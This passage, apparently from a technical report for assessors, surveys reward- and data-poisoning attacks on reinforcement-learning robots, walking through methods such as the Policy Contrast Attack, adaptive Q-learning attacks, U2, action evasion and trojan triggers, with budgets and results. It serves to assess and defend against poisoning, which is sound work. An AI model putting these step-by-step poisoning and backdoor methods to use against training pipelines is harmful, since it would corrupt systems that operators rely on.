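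The same pessimistic penalty that makes a rarely tried action harder to promote also makes it easier to suppress when it is the better one. With 95 successes in 100 runs, route A scores 0.85, while B, with 800 in 1,000, scores 0.77. An attacker can push A below B by relabeling nine of A's successes as failures, compared with 16 without the penalty.

### When false rewards make little difference

Learners that use deep neural networks are too complex for researchers to calculate the smallest successful attack exactly. Researchers instead limit how much of the dataset an attacker can change and measure the damage. The results vary widely, partly because the stored recordings can affect what the robot learns more than the rewards do.

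Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five offline methods. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, with random numbers, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. Many of the resulting policies still performed well. A small grid world shows why. The true reward was −1 for touching lava and +1 for reaching a key. Recorded runs stopped when the agent touched lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there. The pessimistic learner assumed the worst about anything not in the recordings, so it favoured behaviour that kept it in familiar situations longest. That behaviour led to the key under all three kinds of false reward.

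Real robot data can have a similar bias, since operators often stop a run that is going badly. On 15 simulated manipulation tasks, the two methods with the strongest theoretical guarantees of pessimism generally did at least as well when trained with false rewards as plain imitation of the recordings. But false rewards did more harm where the data contained many different behaviours, or where good and bad runs were equally long.

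More behaviours in the data give the attacker more to choose from, but more records of each behaviour make its average harder to change. This is why more runs on B made the attack harder in the example of the two routes. A log with many behaviours and few records of each is therefore probably the easiest to poison.

An assessor can repeat this experiment by retraining the robot's policy with zero, random and reversed rewards. If the robot's behaviour hardly changes, the recordings determine most of what it learns. A carefully aimed attack could still work, because random and reversed rewards don't favour the specific behaviour an attacker might choose.

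### Attacks on deep offline learners

The attacker in Ma and colleagues' paper knows the learning method. *COPA* (2022), a paper on training methods that limit the damage from poisoned data, described poisoning an offline dataset without that knowledge as an open problem. Two years later, *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduced the Policy Contrast Attack, which does this by making bad behaviour look good and good behaviour look bad.

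1. The attacker reverses all the rewards in a copy of the dataset and trains a policy on it. The result is close to the worst policy that the data supports.
2. The attacker trains a set of good policies, five in the main experiments.
3. In the dataset that the victim will use, the attacker raises the rewards of actions close to those of the bad policy.
4. The attacker sets the rewards of actions close to those of the good policies to a low value.

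The budget was large, equal to the total change needed to reverse the sign of a randomly chosen 30% of the rewards. A single reward could change by up to twice the size of the largest reward in the data. The table gives scores for simulated walking and hopping robots, where 100 is roughly the level of an expert policy. "Replay" data comes from a policy that was still learning. TD3+BC, IQL and CQL are widely used offline methods.

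| Robot and data | Learner | No attack | 30% of rewards reversed at random | Policy Contrast Attack | All rewards reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2D, medium | CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
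| Walker2D, replay | IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| Hopper, replay | CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

The Policy Contrast Attack reduced the sum of the six scores by 32%, from 488.4 to 331.4. Random reversal reduced it by 15%, mostly on the Hopper replay data, where it did more damage than the Policy Contrast Attack. On the HalfCheetah replay data, an older attack adapted from online learning cut the score to 1.7. An assessor should try several attacks, because one that fails may be poorly suited to the dataset.

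The Walker2D policy trained on medium data still scored 67.7 with every reward reversed, which fits Li and colleagues' explanation. However, they report that CQL almost failed on all their Walker2D datasets when trained with false rewards. They had removed the records that mark the end of a run, which may account for the difference.

Halving the limit on changes to each reward, while keeping the same total limit, made the Policy Contrast Attack slightly more effective because the attacker could spread the changes over more actions. A filter for extreme rewards would therefore offer weak protection. But the attacker needs the whole dataset, and the attack aims only to make the robot perform badly, not to teach it a target policy.

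Newer attacks need to alter far less data, but they change more than the rewards. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on behaviour that appears rarely in the recordings. The attack groups similar moments, finds the rarest sequences, and alters their recorded states and actions by up to 5% so that they resemble common ones. Poisoning 1% of the data lowered average returns by 83% in tests on three simulated robots and a driving simulator. The loss rose to 90% when the attacker used a trained network to group the moments. For one learner on Walker2D, the loss was still 70% when the attacker had access to only 1% of the dataset.

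The attack also worked on a learner that copies the recorded actions and uses no rewards. Checking every success label would not reveal the attack. The result suggests that rarely tried actions are a weak point for deep learners too, as in the route example, although here the attacker erases rare behaviour instead of changing its labels.

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask how to divide a fixed budget among the records. They use the temporal-difference error, the gap between a record's estimated value and the value the Bellman equation gives it. Records with large errors have a strong influence on learning. Under a limit on the sum of the squared changes, their best solution is to change each record in proportion to its error. At the strongest setting on Walker2D, this attack reduced the return of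 a CQL policy from 3,718 to 681, while random noise reduced it only to 3,152. The return of an IQL policy fell from 1,779 to 1,197, a loss of 33% compared with 82% for CQL, so the choice of learning method can matter as much as the attacker's budget.

Other attacks leave the robot's ordinary performance intact. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) plants a trojan by altering 5% of the records to pair a trigger and a harmful action with a high reward. *UBA-ORL* (2026) uses 10% to 15% of the data for a trojan that activates only when the developer makes the policy "unlearn" part of its training data.

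Yu, Kang and Zhang (2024), in *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*, poison stored rewards so that the policy performs normally after offline training but gets much worse when it later trains online. Wang and colleagues' fleet learns in these two stages, so a good test result after the offline stage would not show that its stored data was clean.

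## Estimating the budget against a robot that is still learning

When a robot learns online, each false reward affects its next actions and therefore its later rewards. This makes the smallest successful attack much harder to calculate than for a stored dataset. But Zhang and colleagues proved lower and upper limits on how much an attacker must be able to change any single reward, and these limits depend only on the value gap and the discount factor. An attacker who can't exceed the lower limit must fail, and one who can exceed the upper limit can succeed.

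### How far false rewards can move a learned value

The learner uses Q-learning, and the attacker may change each reward by at most Δ. The attack succeeds if, at all but a finite number of steps, the learner's table of action values ranks the target action highest in every state the attacker cares about.

Imagine two other learners that go through the same states and actions as the attacked one. The first always receives Δ more than the true reward, and the second always receives Δ less. The attacked learner's estimates can never rise above the first learner's or fall below the second's, because every reward it receives lies between theirs. As with stored data, a shift of Δ at every step moves a value by Δ/(1 − γ). In the long run, the attacked learner's estimate Qₜ therefore stays within this distance of the true value Q*:

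Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Qₜ(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

At best, the attacker raises the value of the target action by the full Δ/(1 − γ) and lowers the value of the best action by the same amount. The two shifts together must cover the value gap. If G is the largest value gap in any state where the attacker has a preference, then

- the attack must fail if Δ < ½(1 − γ) · G
- the attack can succeed if Δ > ½(1 + γ) · G

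The second threshold comes from the same simple attack as Ma and colleagues' upper bound for stored data. Here the attacker shifts each value by Δ/(1 + γ), which never requires changing a reward by more than Δ.

In the two-state task from the previous section, moving is worth 1 less than staying and the discount factor is 0.9. The attack must fail if Δ is below 0.05 and can succeed if it is above 0.95, but the two results don't settle the values in between. For this task, the earlier calculation narrows the range, because changing all four rewards by just over 0.5 makes moving the better choice. No fixed set of smaller changes would do so. It remains open whether an attacker who varies the changes over time could succeed with Δ between 0.05 and 0.5.

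Only the lower threshold can show that a robot is safe, and it's often too small to be useful. With a value gap of 1 and the discount factor of 0.9999 that Wang and colleagues use for their fleet, the threshold is 0.00005. A false success label changes a reward by 1, which is far above the threshold in any task that gives a reward of at most 1 per attempt. The guarantee therefore matters mainly for robots that receive graded progress scores, and only if an independent check limits how wrong a score can be.

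Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action is much better than the others, because a wider gap raises both thresholds. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gap, but this would help only if the attacker's limit stayed the same. The proof also assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate over time.

### Five positions in a row

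Zhang and colleagues tested the thresholds on the row of five positions described earlier. The target policy is to bump into the wall at the far left and move right everywhere else. Bumping into the wall carries a penalty of 0.1 and delays the rest of the journey by one step, so the value gap is about 0.139. This gives thresholds of 0.0069 and 0.132.

The upper threshold comes from a non-adaptive attack, which always changes the reward for a given action in a given state by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, whose changes depend on the learner's current table of values. In their simulations, this attack could make every required change once the limit reached 1. The table shows how many of the first 100,000 steps the learner spent off target, meaning that its values did not yet favour all the actions the attacker wanted.

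| Attack | Largest change allowed | Steps off target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive, designed by hand | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Adaptive, designed by hand | 1 | about 30 |
| Adaptive, improved by machine learning | 1 | 13 |

The adaptive attacks had a limit five times as large, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But non-adaptive attacks improved only slightly with the larger limit, which suggests that most of the difference came from watching the learner. With a limit of 0.1, watching the learner gave no advantage.

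All the attacks still worked at 0.1, which is below both thresholds, 0.132 and 1. Meeting the thresholds is sufficient for success, but this result shows that it isn't necessary. An assessor therefore can't conclude that the robot is safe just because an attacker falls short of them.

### Why it helps to watch the learner

The target policy in this task creates a problem for the non-adaptive attack. Once the learner prefers to move right, it rarely visits the far left, the only place where it can learn to bump into the wall. It acts at random 10% of the time, and half of those actions are moves to the left, so it moves left on 5% of steps. If it starts next to the goal, it needs an average of 20 steps to get one position to the left, 420 to get two and 8,040 to reach the wall. The last figure is close to the 9,430 steps the learner spent off target. In a longer row, each extra position would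 take about 19 times as long as the one before.

The adaptive attack solves this by leading the learner to the wall first:

1. The attacker starts with the state that is farthest from the learner's starting point, in this case the far left.
2. The attacker changes rewards so that the learner prefers to move towards that state.
3. When the learner arrives, the attacker makes the target action there look best.
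4. The attacker moves on to the next-farthest state and leaves the earlier ones alone.

The order matters because if the learner had first learned to move right from the second position, it would no longer reach the wall. In tests on rows of 3 to 12 positions, the number of steps off target grew in proportion to the length of the row for the adaptive attack and exponentially for the non-adaptive one. The mathematical guarantee for the adaptive attack holds only if the attacker cares about just a few states.

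An adaptive attacker also knows exactly how much to change each reward. After a target action, the smallest change that makes it the favourite is

δ = (best other value + small margin − value the update would otherwise give) / α

The attacker's budget depends heavily on the learning rate α. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a single reward could almost replace an old estimate. In the bottle example, α was 0.1. To make the robot prefer tossing after one failed toss, the attacker would have to add more than (0.8 − 0.27)/0.1 = 5.3 to the reward. Changing a success label from 0 to 1 adds only 1, so the attacker would need a series of false labels. The speed of the adaptive attack in the five-position task is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an attack would work on robots that learn slowly from ones and zeros.

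The machine-learned attacks also required training that the table doesn't include. Zhang and colleagues trained them on a simulated victim for 5,000 runs of 1,000 steps, or five million steps in total. Even then, a standard learning algorithm that started from scratch never taught the victim all the target actions in any of four experiments. It needed the hand-designed attack as a starting point, and with it took about 500 steps to teach one of the target policies on a ten-by-ten grid, compared with about 1,000 for the hand-designed attack alone.

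Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks on a neural network that had already learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The attacker's goal was to ruin the network's performance while it continued training. A machine-learned attack did this much faster than one that subtracted 1.1 from every reward. To make the problem manageable, the researchers let only the last layer of the victim's network keep learning.

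### Attacking learners without inside knowledge

The adaptive attacker needs to read the learner's table of values and know how the task works. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups tried to remove these requirements. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called U2, short for "unknown learners in unknown environments". The attacker sees the states, actions and rewards but starts out knowing neither the task nor the learning algorithm. It targets a series of learners that take turns at the same task, such as autopilots that each learn to drive.

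U2 builds on a white-box attack that limits the total change to rewards by never altering the reward for a target action. It lowers the reward for every other action by slightly more than the learner could gain by taking it. In the two-state task, a robot that always moves earns nothing, and staying once would earn it 1. The attacker therefore lowers the reward for staying by just over 1 and leaves the reward for moving alone. Once the robot has learned to move, the attacker changes a reward only when the robot makes a "mistake" and stays. An efficient learner makes fewer and fewer such mistakes, so the average change per step falls towards zero. This is the sublinear cost defined earlier, although in some tasks no attack can achieve it.

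The same principle applies to success labels. The bottle robot succeeds in 80% of placings and 30% of tosses, and its learning rate is 0.1. Suppose it tries the option it rates lower in 5% of attempts. An attacker who wants it to toss bottles can label failed tosses as successes or successful placings as failures.

| | Promote tossing | Suppress placing |
|---|---|---|
| Quickest way to change the robot's preference | 12 tosses in a row labelled as successes | 10 placings in a row labelled as failures |
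| False labels needed for this, on average | about 8 | 8 |
| Attempts before enough of them occur | about 240 | about 10 |
| False labels per 1,000 attempts to keep the preference | about 475 | about 25 |
| Success rate the operator sees afterwards | about 80% | about 30% |

Suppressing the good option takes a much smaller budget because the robot soon stops choosing it. However, the recorded success rate falls from 80% to 30%, which an operator should notice. Promoting tosses takes 19 times the budget to keep up but leaves the records looking normal. An assessor should estimate both budgets because the attack that needs less is also easier to notice.

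In U2, the attacker has to learn how the task works before calculating such penalties. The attacker gives the first few learners rewards of 0 or 1 as if by coin toss, whatever they do. No action is then better than any other, so a learner that is good at finding the best policy has to keep trying them all. The attacker records what happens and works out which descriptions of the task fit the data. When the uncertainty is small enough, the attacker chooses penalties that would work under all of these descriptions and applies them to the remaining learners.

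Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the average cost of U2 approaches zero as the number of learners and the length of their training grow. The number of learners used for exploration grows only with the logarithm of the total number of learners. The proof assumes a finite number of states, all of which every policy can reach, and learners whose share of mistakes falls towards zero. A robot that always explores in 5% of its attempts doesn't meet the last condition, so the attacker's cost per attempt would level off above zero.

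The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. For the two-state task, with 1,000 learners and a 5% chance of error, the rule for ending the exploration phase requires about 15 million observations of each action in each state. That many observations guarantee only that the attack comes within 1 unit per step of the white-box penalty, which is about 1. The rule is cautious, and an attacker who gives up the guarantee could stop much sooner, but a real manipulation task has far more than two states.

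A fleet also differs from the series of learners that U2 exploits, because 16 robots that share one policy act as a single learner. An attacker who gave random rewards during the first part of training would disrupt the same policy that the attack was meant to shape.

### Choosing which updates to poison

Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, consider attacks on deep reinforcement learners that collect a batch of experience, update their policy and then collect the next batch. The attacker can poison only C of the K batches. Within a poisoned batch, the typical change to a reward, measured as a root mean square, must stay below a limit.

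In the VA2C-P attack, the attacker decides how to change the rewards in each batch and whether to use those changes. To choose the changes, the attacker trains a separate network on the true rewards to estimate how good the victim's policy really is, then searches for the changes that would make the next policy worst. The attacker then calculates the next policy with and without the poison. If the two differ by a lot compared with the differences for earlier batches, the attacker poisons the batch. Otherwise, the attacker saves the budget for when the victim is more vulnerable.

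Sun and colleagues tested this on four learning algorithms and five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to making a two-legged robot walk. Two of the algorithms trained for 1,000 episodes and the other two for 80,000 steps. In almost every case, VA2C-P reduced the victims' rewards more than a version that chose its batches at random. Changing rewards in random directions often did little, and sometimes the victim learned better than it would have without the attack. This can happen when a change steers the learner away from a good action and it discovers something better.

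In two of the tasks, a version of the attack with a target policy taught the victims to always go right. Another version, which could choose whether to alter states, actions or rewards in each batch, did more damage than one limited to a single kind of change. The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker couldn't see the victim's policy. This "black-box" attacker still knew the victim's learning algorithm and trained an imitation of the victim on the same data.

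The attacker also needs access to the whole batch before the victim learns from it. That would be unrealistic for someone standing next to a robot, but an insider might have it in a system like Physical Intelligence's, which collects several hundred labelled attempts before each round of training. For such a system, an assessor should ask whether anyone can edit the labels between collection and training, and whether the company would notice if one batch caused an unusually large change in the policy.

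### Cheap attacks on simulated walkers

Xu and colleagues removed the need to know the victim's algorithm or copy the victim. Their attacker starts with a randomly generated policy, which assigns an arbitrary action to every state, and uses it in one of two ways. In the action evasion attack, the attacker penalises the victim for actions close to those the random policy would choose. The victim learns to avoid these actions, which in some states are the ones it needs. In the action inducing attack, the attacker penalises all other actions instead, so the victim learns to act much like the random policy. Both attacks require fewer penalties over time because the victim learns to avoid the penalised actions.

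The tests covered eight simulated tasks and six learning algorithms. The victims trained for 80,000 to 120,000 steps on the four simple control tasks and for 600,000 steps on the four locomotion tasks. The results below are for Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. Each is the best score that any version of the policy reached during training, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, TD3 and SAC, two widely used algorithms for continuous movement, scored 3,502 and 3,496.

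| Learner | Attack | 0.5% of steps altered | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Penalties at random times | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3 | Action evasion | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3 | Action inducing | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |
| SAC | Penalties at random times | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC | Action evasion | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC | Action inducing | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |

The action evasion attack had little effect on SAC at 0.5% and destroyed its performance at 2%, so a robot that withstands a small attack in a test may fail completely under one a few times larger. But a larger budget didn't always help the attacker. The action inducing attack did less damage to both learners at 2% than at 1%.

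The attack altered only 2% of the steps, but each penalty was 25 points, while a trained Hopper earns about 3.5 points per step. Over 12,000 altered steps, the penalties could total 300,000 points, about 14% of what a fully trained policy would earn in the same 600,000 steps. Across the eight tasks, the limit on a single change was between 3.3 and 6.7 times the normal range of the average reward per step. A filter for extreme rewards would probably catch penalties of this size, and a robot that learns from labels of 0 and 1 could never receive them.

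The attacks had little effect in a few cases, such as against the learner dueling DQN on a simulated moon landing. Xu and colleagues suggest that this learner may not have been efficient enough, since their method relies on the victim quickly learning to avoid penalties. The stronger attack also varied by learner and task. Action evasion was much stronger against one learner on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, while action inducing was stronger against another in a task of driving a car up a hill.

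An attacker who reverses the sign of every reward soon runs out of budget, because the attack uses some of it at every step. With 1% of steps altered on Hopper, TD3 still scored 3,157 and SAC 3,521. Developers who test only this attack could wrongly conclude that their robot is safe.

Xu and colleagues also compared action evasion with VA2C-P on Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, using the budget rules of Sun and colleagues. The learner's average reward per episode fell from 30.07 to 25.49 under VA2C-P and to 14.75 under action evasion. Action evasion took 136 seconds to compute, compared with 7,050 for VA2C-P. The comparison covered only one task and one learner, but it shows that an attack can be effective without a detailed model of the learner.

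### Teaching a simulated robot a chosen behaviour

Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present a simple way to teach the victim a target policy instead of just ruining its performance. The attacker lowers each reward in proportion to the distance between the victim's action and the target action:

false reward = true reward − Δ · distance from the target action

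The distance runs from 0 to 1. In tasks with a few separate actions, it's 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. The attacker doesn't need to know the true rewards, the learning algorithm or how the task works. Xu and Singh call the attack the "adaptive target attack", but it's non-adaptive by Zhang and colleagues' definition because it ignores the learner's internal state.

The table shows some of the results for three kinds of target policy. Random policies were arbitrary, expert policies performed about as well as a good learner could, and medium policies were in between. The distances are averages over all of training, including the early part when the victim had learned little.

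| Task and learner | Target policy | Average distance without attack | With attack | Average change to the reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm), double DQN | random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole), dueling DQN | expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, DDPG | random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Hopper, DDPG | expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged walker), SAC | random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
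| Walker2d, SAC | medium | 0.50 | 0.33 | 9.9 |

In Acrobot, the victim took the attacker's chosen action on 98% of steps. Walker2d was much harder to attack. With the medium target policy, the average distance fell only from 0.50 to 0.33, and the attack changed each reward by an average of 9.9 points, about twice the 4.6 or so points per step that even the expert policy earned. The attacker therefore supplied most of the learning signal in this case, although Xu and Singh describe their budgets as limited.

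In other tests, the attack stopped once it had used up a fixed total budget. The victim kept to the target actions for a long time and then moved away from them slowly, because it rarely tried other actions and so rarely saw their true rewards. An alternative attack that also added reward for target actions used up its budget early, and the victim recovered sooner. An operator who removes an attacker's access should therefore also check the policy, since training on correct rewards may take a long time to repair it.

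### Work since 2023

The 2026 attack of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, mentioned earlier, has the same two stages as U2. The survey by Wu and colleagues covers later attacks on teams of learners and on the human preference ratings used to train language models. It also describes experiments in which consistently shifted rewards slowed learning even though the system verified the timestamps of its data, which show when a reward arrived but not whether it was correct.

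Newer attacks don't always require the attacker to know less. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), like Zhang and colleagues six years earlier, assumes that the attacker knows both the task and the learning algorithm. The paper studies a learner that controls equipment in a wireless network. Whenever the learner seems to be doing well, the attacker reverses the sign of its reward or scales the reward down.

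### What changes with a physical robot

All the experiments in this section took place in simulation, where several things are easier for an attacker than with a physical robot.

Simulated attackers can add almost any number to the reward at every step, whereas in *Learning from Fleet Experience* an operator gives one label to a whole attempt. Someone who controls that label can reject an entire attempt but can't penalise a single movement within it. To discourage one way of gripping a bottle, the attacker would have to mark whole attempts as failures, and the learner would have to work out what those attempts had in common. This probably makes detailed target policies harder to teach, while a simple choice between two ways of doing a task remains easy to influence.

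Robots can collect within hours as much experience as the Hopper training used. At 30 steps per second, one robot would take about five and a half hours to collect those 600,000 steps, and the fleet of Wang and colleagues records around 60 hours of movement, or about 6.5 million steps, in a four-hour run. But if each attempt lasts three to five minutes and gets one label, those 60 hours yield only 720 to 1,200 labels. The strongest Hopper attack altered 12,000 rewards, or 2% of the total. Two percent of 1,000 labels is only 20, and it's unclear from the Hopper results whether 20 false labels would be enough, because each one affects thousands of steps. Attacks need millions of steps when the attacker must practise on a copy of the victim or explore an unknown task, and either would be hard without a good simulator of the robot.

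Simulated robots can also fail repeatedly without interrupting training, because the program puts a fallen robot back at the start. At a real site, a person often has to reset the scene, and a robot that failed for hours would attract attention long before the attack was complete. Such attention protects better against attacks that ruin performance than against attacks that aim for a slightly different behaviour that still gets the job done.

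Finally, most of the simulated victims began with no useful skills, whereas the fleet robots start from a policy trained on human demonstrations. Such a policy may never try the action an attacker wants, in which case the attacker has no chance to reward it. Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes that the learner eventually tries everything. For a physical robot, an assessor should first check the recordings for which harmful behaviours already occur and how often. If the robot tosses one bottle in 20, the budget in the example above is about eight false labels spread over 240 attempts. If it tosses one in 1,000, the same eight labels would take about 12,000 attempts, unless the attacker can also make the robot toss more often.

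## Testing whether a task can be poisoned cheaply at all

Attacks such as U2, whose total tampering grows sublinearly, need less tampering per episode as the learner makes fewer mistakes. In some tasks, no attacker can achieve this reduction. Since 2021, researchers have developed tests to identify such tasks.

### Paying only for departures

Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with following the best policy from the start. For a "no-regret" learner, this total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode falls towards zero. An attacker can exploit this. Suppose false rewards make the target policy look best, and every episode in which the learner departs from it costs the learner at least ε in reward. Then

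number of departures ≤ regret / ε

If an attacker changes rewards only after a departure, the total change is at most the number of departures times the largest change in one episode. If regret equals the square root of the number of episodes T and ε is 0.1, there are at most 1,000 departures in 10,000 episodes (10%) and 10,000 in a million (1%).

For this to work, the attacker has to leave the target policy's rewards unchanged. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* points out that the learner ends up following that policy almost all the time, so adding even a small bonus to the reward for each target action would make the total change grow in proportion to T.

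### One decision and one label

The simplest case is a task with a single decision, called a bandit. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who replaces the reward of every action except the target with 0. With success labels, this means marking every alternative as a failure. The attacker doesn't need to know any success rates.

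Their main example of a learner is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". At attempt t, it gives each action a score and picks the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(8 ln t / times tried)

The second term is a bonus for actions the learner has rarely tried. The table applies this formula to the bottle robot when an attacker marks every placing as a failure. Placing succeeds 80% of the time, so the attacker has to flip the labels on four of every five placings. The calculation assumes that the average for tossing equals its true success rate.

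| True success rate of tossing | Attempts | Placings | Labels flipped | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10,000 | about 490 | about 390 | 3.9% |
| 30% | 1,000,000 | about 1,150 | about 920 | 0.09% |
| 3% | 1,000,000 | about 66,000 | about 53,000 | 5.3% |
| 0% | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 | 40% |

With a true success rate of 30%, a hundred times as many attempts take only 2.4 times as many false labels. If tossing succeeds only 3% of the time, the attack is still possible but takes nearly 60 times as many false labels. Rangi and colleagues prove a limit with the same pattern. For a learner like this one, the number of false labels needed grows at most in proportion to log T divided by the square of the target action's true average reward.

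If tossing never succeeds, this attack fails. Both options then look worthless, and the robot divides its attempts evenly between them. To make tossing look better, the attacker has to falsely label some tosses as successes throughout training, because every correctly labelled failure pulls the average back towards 0. The number of false labels needed is then proportional to the number of attempts. An assessor can therefore begin by checking whether a harmful behaviour ever earns a genuine success label, as tossing does when the bottle lands upright.

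Whatever rewards it receives, UCB eventually tries every action at least ln(T/2) times in T attempts, or about 13 times in a million. Rangi and colleagues use this to prove that an attack can't keep UCB away from the best action for a lasting share of its attempts if the attack's total change to the rewards grows more slowly than log T.

### Why two steps can be harder to attack

In a one-step task, making an alternative worth 0 is enough if the target is worth more than 0. With two or more steps, this may not be enough, because the alternative can lead to a better situation later. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example of this.

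A robot acts twice per episode. It is in place A or place B, and each time it either stays or moves to the other place. Staying earns 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B. Moving earns 1 from either place. The attacker wants the robot to always stay, and can interfere only when the robot moves. All rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

Staying at A twice earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The table compares this with moving to B and then staying, under different kinds of interference with the move.

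| What the attacker does when the robot moves | Moving, then staying | Staying twice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Changes the reward to 0 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Makes the robot stay in A instead | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Makes the robot stay in A and changes the reward to 0 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Changes the reward to −0.2, if negative rewards are possible | −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.5 |

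The attacker needs to both lower the reward and swap the action, or else set the reward below 0. Lowering the reward without making it negative isn't enough because the robot still reaches B, where staying earns more reward. Swapping the action alone produces only a tie.

The paper proves that the combined attack works in any task where every target action has a positive average reward. The attack requires no knowledge of the task, and the total tampering it needs is on the order of √T divided by the smallest of those averages. No attack that uses a lower order of tampering works against every good learner, because at least one published learner withstands smaller amounts.

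When rewards have no limits, false rewards alone are enough, and the total tampering required is again of order √T. The attacker doesn't have to learn where each action leads, because each penalty is large enough to outweigh anything the robot could gain in the rest of the episode. In an episode of 200 steps with true rewards between 0 and 1, an early penalty would be around 200, which even a simple filter would catch.

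The example also depends on where the robot starts. If it always starts in A, a robot that has learned to stay never reaches B. The attacker could then lower the reward for staying in B as well. This would alter the robot's rewards only when it goes to B, so the attack would require little total change. The impossibility result requires the robot to follow the target policy in B too, which matters if it sometimes starts there.

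Neither result clearly covers robots that receive one success label per attempt. The reward is 0 at every step before the last, so the guarantee for the combined attack doesn't apply. But an attacker who controls the label and watches the whole attempt can mark it as a failure if the robot departed from the target at any point. In the two-place example, this would be like cancelling the 0.6 earned in B because of how the robot got there. The attempt then resembles a single decision, and the attack may need little poisoning if the target behaviour sometimes succeeds. This is an inference, since the proofs assume that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action.

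### When one false reward affects several actions

So far, we have assumed that the robot keeps a separate average reward for each action. Most robots generalise, so a false reward for one movement also changes their estimates for others, which can make an attack harder.

Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, give an example with three actions. The learner describes each action by two numbers, called features, and predicts its reward as a weighted sum of them. Suppose that for a robot placing bottles the features are tilt and speed:

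| Action | Tilt | Speed | True reward (both weights are 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright and slow (the target) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tilted right and fast | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tilted left and fast | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The attacker leaves the target's reward at 1, which fixes the weight for speed at 1, so only the weight for tilt, w, can change. The predicted rewards for the two fast actions, which tilt in opposite directions, are then 2 + w and 2 − w. These always add up to 4, so lowering one raises the other. At least one is always 2 or more, so the target, with a reward of 1, can't look best.

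If the robot couldn't tilt left, the attack would work, because setting w to −2 would lower the predicted reward for tilting right to 0. The task is also always open to attack if the actions share no features and the attacker can lower rewards freely.

Here, "not attackable" means only that at least one no-regret learner resists every attack of sublinear cost. In this example, that learner is LinUCB, a standard method that adds an exploration bonus to the weighted sum. An attack of sublinear cost might still succeed against another learner on the same task.

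### The 2026 test

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend this test to tasks with many steps. They assume a linear decision process, in which the rewards and the probabilities of each next state are weighted sums of d features of the current state and action. The features can be complicated, such as the output of a neural network.

Let φ(s, a) be the features of action a in state s, and let θₕ be the true reward weights at step h. The assessor chooses a target policy π† and looks for false reward weights θ†ₕ that make the gap ε as large as possible. Three conditions must hold at every step, the first two in every state the target policy can reach at that step:

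1. Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a
2. φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ
3. ‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d

The first condition requires the target action to have a higher value than every alternative by at least ε, where Q† is the action value under the false rewards. The second leaves the reward for every target action unchanged, so the attacker doesn't have to alter any rewards while the robot does what the attacker wants. The third limits the size of the false weights. Because it involves their squares, the problem is a quadratic program, and it is convex, like the calculation for stored datasets.

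If the largest possible gap is positive, a sublinear attack exists against any no-regret learner. A gap of 0.01 allows ten times as many departures as a gap of 0.1. If the largest possible gap is zero or negative, at least one standard learner resists every sublinear attack. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such a task "intrinsically robust", because it can protect a learner that has no special defences.

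The two-place example has a gap of −0.1, the difference between 0.5 and 0.6, if rewards are kept at 0 or above. The third condition as written would allow a reward of −0.2 for moving, which would make the gap positive. An assessor should therefore replace that condition with the real limits on the robot's reward. If the condition instead limits each change, the test is closely related to the per-step thresholds of Zhang and colleagues.

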